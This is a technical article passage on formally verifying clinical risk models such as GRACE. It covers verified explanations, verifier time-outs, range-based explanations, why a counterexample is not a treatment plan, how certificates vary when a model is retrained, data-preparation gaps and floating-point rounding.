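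Both explanations are correct. This model classifies a patient as high-risk only if their blood pressure is at least 140 and their age is at least 70, so either of the man's values is enough to rule that out. A doctor who saw only the explanation with his age might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use blood pressure. A factor left out of an explanation may also still be medically important.

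The eight GRACE factors form only 256 possible sets, so a program could check them all. If a doctor doubts a reading, the most useful explanation is one that leaves it out.

Full ranges again allow patients who can't exist. The guarantee still holds, but a program may keep diastolic pressure in the explanation only because of a counterexample in which it is higher than systolic pressure. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such links between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

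### What happens when the verifier runs out of time

The algorithm assumes that every check ends in a proof or a counterexample. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban show how a time-out affects it, using their nine-input breast-cancer network. They allowed each input to change by up to 0.6, a large change for a case whose values run from 0.2 to 1.0. The verifier proved that the first five inputs could vary, found a counterexample for the sixth and timed out on the seventh.

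The standard procedure then fixes the seventh input, as if the verifier had found a counterexample. The eighth input is free, the verifier times out again on the ninth, and the explanation consists of inputs six, seven and nine. The explanation is sound, but it mixes an input that can change the category (six) with two on which the verifier reached no answer (seven and nine).

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban instead label the seventh input "unknown" and let it keep varying during the later checks. This allowed the verifier to find counterexamples for both the eighth and ninth inputs. The new explanation has four inputs instead of three, but three of the four now have a counterexample.

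The difference is much larger on a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons that classifies handwritten digits. The standard procedure took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels, all because their checks timed out. The new version took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels, 207 of which had a counterexample. These figures are averages over only three images, and both explanations cover more than half of the image.

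De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's program, FaVeX, also saves time by reusing work, since each check differs from the previous one by only one or a few inputs. When it searches for a counterexample, it starts from the point that came closest to changing the category last time and varies only the newly released inputs. On a digit-recognition network with 20 neurons, the average time per explanation fell from 183 seconds with the basic algorithm to 21 seconds.

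The order in which the program releases the inputs affects the size of the explanation. On a small traffic-sign network, an order from earlier work produced explanations with 737 inputs on average. FaVeX starts with the inputs that, when released alone, come least close to changing the category, and its explanations averaged 352 inputs for the same network and images. The length of an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a decision was.

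Apart from the breast-cancer example, all these tests used images. A risk model is far easier to check because it has fewer inputs. The heart-disease network, for example, has 13 inputs and would need only 13 checks.

### Ranges instead of single values

An explanation such as "low-risk because the pressure is 138" applies only to patients with exactly that pressure. An inflated explanation, the subject of the 2023 study by Izza and colleagues, replaces the single value with a range. The program finds an explanation and then widens the range of each factor in it, while the other factors can take any value.

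For the 66-year-old man, the explanation based on blood pressure widens to "low-risk at any pressure below 140, whatever the age", and the one based on age widens to "low-risk at any age below 70, whatever the pressure". These ranges are exact for decision trees because the program can move from one threshold to the next without missing anything in between.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 data sets, several of them medical.

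| Data set | Risk factors | Factors in the average explanation | Average time, including ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 7 | 3.7 | 0.33 s |
| Heart disease | 13 | 5.5 | 0.23 s |
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 1.7 | 0.41 s |
| Breast cancer, diagnosis | 30 | 11.9 | 0.45 s |
| Breast cancer, prognosis | 33 | 19.9 | 144 s |
| Heart scans | 44 | 19.7 | 2.1 s |

For heart disease, fewer than half of the factors were enough to determine the category, and the program found them and their ranges in a quarter of a second. The study counts threshold intervals to measure how far the ranges grew, so it doesn't show whether a typical range was 3 or 30 mmHg wide.

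Rocha Filho and colleagues used a more practical measure, the number of people in the data set who fall within all the ranges of one patient's explanation. They trained small neural networks on 12 data sets. For diabetes, with eight risk factors and 768 people, an explanation covered an average of 7.4 people with Onestep and 8.9 with Twostep. For breast cancer, with 30 factors, it covered 1.06 with Onestep and 1.07 with Twostep. For Parkinson's disease, with 22 factors, it covered 1.03 with both methods. These counts include the patient, so the breast cancer and Parkinson's explanations applied to almost nobody else. The improvement of up to 72.6% that the paper highlights comes from a data set on types of glass.

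Coverage is likely to be low when there are many factors. If an explanation had 20 ranges and each independently included 70% of people, only 0.08% of people would fall within all 20. This is a serious weakness for learning general rules about the model. It matters less to a doctor with one patient, because the ranges only need to cover the errors in that patient's measurements.

Ranges also guarantee only the model's output class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes this limit and explains the model's confidence instead. For the patient with a ten-year risk of 7.3%, a verified range would guarantee only that the risk stays below the 7.5% threshold. It could include some combinations of values with a risk of 2% and others with a risk of 7.4%.

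### Showing the counterexample to a doctor

Martins suggests that when the GRACE tool labels a patient "not confident", it should also show the counterexample, an artificial patient in a different category, so that the doctor can judge how far to trust the result. Martins admits that one such patient may not be very informative, but notes that Spin can produce all of them or stop at a chosen number. The thesis doesn't include any examples, and no doctor assessed the idea.

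Some counterexamples are much more useful to a doctor than others. For the 52-year-old man with a score of 156, Spin might return a man of 48 with a heart rate of 75, a pressure of 97 and a creatinine of 0.9. All four numbers differ from the patient's own, so the doctor can't tell which of them matters. A program can simplify the example by restoring the patient's real values one at a time, as long as the artificial patient stays low-risk. Here it can restore the heart rate, pressure and creatinine, so only the age has to differ.

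Izza and colleagues use the term "contrastive explanation" for a smallest set of factors that can change the category in this way. Every verified explanation must fix at least one factor from each contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the factors in that contrastive explanation could vary, and the category could change.

Showing every counterexample would give people too much to read, since the man's box contains about 460. Martins therefore connects the proposal to Local Rule-Based Explanations (LORE), a method that samples artificial patients around the real one, fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs and reads rules from it. One rule explains the patient's current category, and others describe changes that would lead to a different one. During the thesis work, the Coimbra group began collaborating with an Italian team on a LORE-based complement to the GRACE tool.

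For this man, LORE would probably produce the rule that he would be low-risk if he were under 50. That is a far better summary than 460 artificial patients, but the rule has two exceptions among the 2,079 combinations in his box. At 48 or 49, with a heart rate of 85, a pressure of 97 and a creatinine of 1.1, he has 145.2 points and is still high-risk. A random sample of 100 combinations would miss both exceptions about nine times in ten.

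Rocha Filho and colleagues raise the same objection to Anchors, another method that produces rules without a guarantee. But such methods can work together with a verifier. A rule made of ranges describes a box, which the verifier can check like any other box. LORE could suggest a short rule, and the verifier could then prove it or return an exception.

### Why a counterexample is not a treatment plan

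Suppose a patient is high-risk and the counterexample is the same patient with lower blood pressure. The counterexample shows only what the model would return for different inputs, so it doesn't show that lowering the patient's blood pressure would reduce the risk.

The mistake is easy to see in GRACE, because a low blood pressure adds points. The 54-year-old man with a pressure of 112 mmHg has 150 points. With a pressure of 123 mmHg and everything else unchanged, he would have 144.5 and be low-risk. Doctors would not conclude that raising his blood pressure makes him safer, because a low pressure after a heart attack can be a sign that the heart is pumping weakly, and a drug that raised the reading would not repair the heart.

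In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates

P(event | pressure = 123, other values),

which is how often the event happens among patients who arrive with that pressure. A decision about treatment depends on

P(event | do(pressure = 123), other values),

where "do" means that somebody brings the pressure to 123. The two can differ widely when something else, such as the weakness of the heart, affects both the pressure and the outcome. A verifier can prove statements about the model's formula, but no proof about the formula turns the first quantity into the second.

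A counterexample may also hold the other factors fixed when a treatment would change them. In the invented score, a man with a pressure of 140 mmHg and a creatinine of 1.20 mg/dL has exactly 80 points and is high-risk. At a pressure of 135 mmHg, he would have 78 points and be low-risk. But some blood-pressure drugs raise creatinine. If a drug lowered his pressure by 10 mmHg and raised his creatinine by 0.25 mg/dL, he would lose 4 points and gain 5, so he would remain high-risk with 81. The higher score would not show that the drug had harmed him, because a rise in creatinine caused by a drug may not mean the same thing as a rise in an untreated patient.

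Randomised trials show that lowering high blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes in many people. The doctor can use the counterexample only to describe how a different measurement would have changed the score, such as "with a reading of 135 instead of 140, the score would have put him in the low-risk category".

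## What a proof loses when the model is retrained or deployed

A hospital may retrain its model when new records come in, and the program doctors use is rarely identical to the description the verifier received. In either case, the proof still holds for the model the verifier checked, but it may not apply to the one that rates the patient's risk.

### Ten networks that differ only by chance

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training cases. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so training on the same data with different seeds produces different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed affects the number of certificates.

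Researchers trained ten networks of one design to recognize handwritten digits and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped each run once the network reached a set accuracy (99.4% for digits, 84% for frost), so networks for the same task were almost equally accurate. α,β-CROWN then had five minutes per image to try to prove local robustness for the same 100 test images.

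| Images | Noise level | Average number certified | Standard deviation across the ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The largest difference in the number of certified images between two networks that differed only in their random seed was 83 out of 100. At least 83 images therefore had a certificate under one network but not the other.

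The frost results are less dramatic. At most noise levels, the count varied across networks only slightly more than the standard deviation of about 5 expected if chance decided each image separately. Part of that spread could come from networks that are harder to verify rather than less robust, because the verifier may have run out of time on some images. The digit networks are also so accurate that they nearly always agree on the category itself, so the study shows that certificates vary but not that patients would change category.

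Le and Cao warn against choosing the seed with the most certificates. When they split the 100 images into halves, the certificate counts on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for frost, so a network with a high count may not do as well on new cases. This matters for anyone who quotes a figure such as "90% of patients certified" as a property of a method. It matters less to a doctor who runs the check on a current patient, because that certificate is true of the network in use.

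### One patient's risk across refitted models

Medical statisticians have studied a related question, which is how far one patient's predicted risk would move if researchers had developed the model on a different sample of patients. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend estimating this as follows:

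1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original records, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Repeat every step of the model's development on the new sample.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of each original patient.
4. Do this at least 200 times and compare the predictions.

For a model with a threshold, the classification instability index is the share of refitted models that put the patient in a different category from the original model.

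Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, applied the method to deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs. When they developed the model on all 40,830 patients, the refitted models gave estimates between 15% and 25% for someone with a predicted risk of 20%. With a random 500 of those patients, the range was from about 0% to 80%.

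The c-statistic, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal this. It is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the event than to one who did not. It was 0.82 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one.

With a threshold of 10%, the instability index for the large model was small except in patients very close to the threshold. A local check would probably flag most of those patients anyway. But for the small model, some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in a refitted model. Such a patient could easily have a certificate, since 20% is well above the threshold, and the local check would then miss the problem.

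Machine learning models can have the same instability. Riley and Collins developed a random forest on 752 of the GUSTO patients with the software's default settings, and the refitted forests gave a patient with a predicted risk of 10% anything from 0% to 50%. Limiting each tree to three levels cut the average change from 4.7 percentage points to 1.9, about the same as for a penalised regression. They also argue that explaining individual predictions from an unstable model is futile. This objection applies to verified explanations too. They are exact for the fitted model, but the next version may need a different set of risk factors to determine the same patient's category.

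*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) recommends that models give the uncertainty of each patient's risk, but advises doctors against presenting it to every patient by default. One of its examples is a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models is 4.7%, so he would decide against the biopsy if he went by the average.

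In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) describe two views of a model and consider both necessary. One treats the model as a fixed product, and the other treats it as one output of a development process that would produce a different model if repeated. A certificate applies only to the fixed product. Retraining repeats the process, so the certificate does not cover the resulting model.

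They also measured how much the second view adds when researchers test a model on new patients. They developed a heart-attack model on 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717 others. Uncertainty about the model accounted for 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. For net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones, it accounted for 26% of the variance at a threshold of 10% and 58% at 2%.

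### Certified low-risk by one model and high-risk by another

With published coefficients, one can check the same patient under several fitted models. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) gives two models for death within 30 days of a heart attack, one fitted to 17,796 GUSTO patients and the other to 500 of them. Both use the same risk factors, and their c-statistics in a separate group of 23,034 patients were 0.814 and 0.810. The 2026 model of Sadatsafavi and colleagues is a third model of the same form.

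Take a man of 54 with a pulse of 74, a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg, mild signs of heart failure (Killip class II) and no earlier heart attack. His heart attack is at the site that the models use as their baseline. For the larger model, the logarithm of the odds is

−2.084 + 0.078 × 54 + 0.767 × 2 − 0.077 × 100 + 0.018 × 74 = −2.706,

which is a risk of 6.3%. The pressure enters as 100 because the models treat all higher values as 100. The box allows 4 years, 5 beats per minute and 3 mmHg in either direction, and the threshold is 10%.

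| Patients used to fit the model | His risk | Lowest and highest risk in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,796 | 6.3% | 4.3% to 9.1% | low-risk, locally robust |
| 500 | 16.1% | 11.4% to 22.4% | high-risk, locally robust |
| 1,231 | 4.3% | 3.3% to 5.5% | low-risk, locally robust |

All three certificates are correct, but one contradicts the other two. Most of the disagreement comes from how the models weight signs of heart failure. Each step in Killip class adds 0.767 to the log-odds in the largest model but 1.351 in the smallest. Without those signs, the man's risk would be 3.0% in one and 4.7% in the other, and both would certify him as low-risk.

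These two models rank patients equally well, but the one trained on fewer patients overestimates high risks. Anyone who could compare them would trust the one trained on 17,796 patients. A hospital with only 500 records can't make that comparison, and its verifier would report the certificate for "high-risk" without any warning.

Models fitted to the same data can also give different risks for the same patient. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five types of model to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. For one patient, ridge regression gave a risk of 2.8%, above the 2% threshold, while a neural network gave 1.2% and ordinary logistic regression 1.1%. All three models had the same c-statistic, 0.84.

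This example is weaker than it looks. The ridge model's specificity was zero, so it placed every patient at or above 2%, and its "high-risk" rating does not distinguish this patient from the others. The published rates for the other two models imply that they disagreed about more than 2,000 patients, but those rates are doubtful. They also imply that about 5% of the patients the network placed below 2% had a clot, which does not fit the good calibration that Yusufujiang and colleagues report for it.

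### Repeating the check, or checking several models

The simplest way to handle retraining is to run the check again on the new model and store the model's version with every certificate. For a score like GRACE, this takes a fraction of a second per patient. It requires a lot of computation for large networks and long lists of past patients.

If the verifier has proved that the old model's margin is at least m everywhere in the box, and the new model's margin differs from it by less than m there, the category can't have changed and the old certificate can carry over. For the man of 54, the largest model's log-odds stay at least 0.11 below the threshold, but the smallest model's are about 1.06 higher throughout the box, so his certificate doesn't carry over from the largest model to the smallest. This shortcut would mostly help with minor updates.

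Rerunning the check does not reveal whether the next refit would reverse the result. For that, a hospital could refit the model B times, as Riley and Collins recommend, and require that

for every model b from 1 to B and every x' in N(x), f_b(x') = f(x).

This requires one check for each of the B refitted versions instead of a single check. With 200 refitted versions of a score the size of GRACE, the search would take about ten seconds per patient. BaVerLy needed at least three and a half minutes per image, and at that rate 200 checks would take nearly 12 hours.

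Fewer patients would also get a certificate, since a single odd refit is enough to prevent one. Reporting the share of models that certify each category would be more informative. For the man of 54, two of the three models certify "low-risk" at a threshold of 10%. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the largest of these models, used a threshold of 2% for more aggressive treatment. At that threshold, all three models certify him as high-risk, so their disagreement at 10% would not affect the decision.

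A hospital could also try to make the refitted models' predictions more consistent. Training on data from more patients is the surest way, but the data takes time to collect. Averaging many refitted models also reduces the variation. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) notes this and proposes a training method that aims to do the same with a single model. An average of 200 networks is one model and needs only one certificate, but the verifier has to handle 200 times as many neurons at once.

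### Data preparation that the verifier never sees

Software usually converts units, averages repeated readings and fills in missing values before measurements reach a model. A verifier that receives only the network therefore checks a box around the prepared numbers. If the software replaces a missing creatinine with the typical value of 1.0 mg/dL, a certificate for 0.9 to 1.1 is based on that default and may not include the patient's actual level.

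*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this gap can be to close. The study checked software that looks for early faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn it. A Python program condenses a long series of speed and friction measurements into histograms. Two neural networks, each with ten hidden neurons, then use the histograms to recognise two types of fault and their urgency.

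The networks were small enough for Marabou to settle every question about them. The Python program was the obstacle. Longuet and colleagues state that no formal analysis tool exists for Python, and they considered the calculations too complex for formal reasoning in any case. They therefore estimated the program's effect:

1. Add noise to the original series ten times and run the preparation program on each version.
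2. Record the lowest and highest value in each bar of the ten histograms.
3. Ask Marabou to prove that the network gives the same category for every histogram between those limits.

Marabou's proof in the third step is sound, but the limits are only an estimate. Real noise could produce a histogram outside them, so the proof may miss a failure. The limits also include combinations of bars that no real series would produce, so Marabou may find a counterexample that could never occur. In one case with 0.5% noise, it found a histogram that moved a fault from the lowest urgency to the next level, but the method doesn't show whether a real series could produce that histogram.

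With only ten runs, an eleventh has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside their range if a bar's height varies continuously at random. Longuet and colleagues found that 100 runs widened the limits by only about 2% while taking roughly nine times as long, so they kept to ten. This suggests most runs that fall outside the limits do so by a small amount, but even a 2% difference may change the category if the network is close to its decision boundary.

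For a medical risk model, the gap is often easier to close. Unit conversions and averages are weighted sums, so a developer can put them in front of the network as an extra layer, much as the runway study added a neuron for brightness. The verifier then starts from the raw measurements and produces a full certificate. This requires the developer to keep the preparation simple from the beginning, whereas Longuet and colleagues had to work with an algorithm that nobody had designed for verification.

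### Translation by hand

A proof can also fail to hold for the original model because somebody made a mistake when copying that model into the verifier's language. Martins's comparison on 460 patients could not rule out such a mistake for GRACE.

For a banded score, a much stronger test takes little computation. The fully banded GRACE table has 56,448 combinations, and running both programs on each one at the lower and upper end of every numerical band takes about 900,000 comparisons. This would expose any wrong number of points and any misplaced threshold. A neural network has far too many possible inputs for this test.

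For networks, the usual solution is automatic translation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites work that translates a network into C so that a general program verifier can analyse it. This avoids copying errors and makes the check easy to repeat after retraining. But the hospital has to trust the translator, and an error in it would affect every model it translates. The proof also covers the software on the ward only if the hospital runs the same C code there.

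### Rounding

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but a computer using standard double precision can lose the 1 in the first addition and return 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

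Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can break proofs. They developed an efficient search for inputs that change a network's classification where a complete verifier had declared it robust. Le and Cao cite a 2025 set of test problems on which rounding made 3% of verifiers' answers wrong.

Rounding occurs both in the verifier's own calculation and in the network when it runs, and the two need different remedies. The verifier can use sound rounding, which replaces each intermediate result with a lower and an upper machine number that are certain to enclose the exact value. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that does this, but only on ordinary processors, not graphics chips, and users can switch it off for a faster analysis. Exact fractions would avoid rounding altogether,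 but the 2026 paper on floating-point execution reports that one certifier based on them is prohibitively slow for large networks.

A verifier with sound rounding proves a statement about the network in exact arithmetic, but the hospital's computer rounds its results. According to *TAO* (2025), deployed systems may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and removing that variation slows them down and takes engineering work. A simpler solution is to require a slightly larger margin. If rounding can change the network's margin by at most e, the verifier has to prove that the margin stays above e instead of above zero. Somebody must work out e for the deployed software, and patients with a smaller margin lose their certificates.

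In a small risk model, rounding error would invalidate the proof for very few patients. Rounding typically changes a predicted risk by far less than a thousandth of a percentage point, whereas a blood pressure change of a few mmHg can move it by several tenths of a point. Jia and Rinard had to search for the inputs that caused failures, and a patient's data is unlikely to match one by chance.

The exception is a score with sudden jumps. In double precision, 1.1 + 0.1 equals 1.2000000000000002. If a band includes creatinine values up to 1.2 mg/dL, a program that reaches 1.2 by adding 0.1 to 1.1 puts the patient in the next band and assigns the wrong points. Storing creatinine as a whole number of tenths avoids the error with almost no extra work, as long as both the doctor's program and the verifier's description do it.
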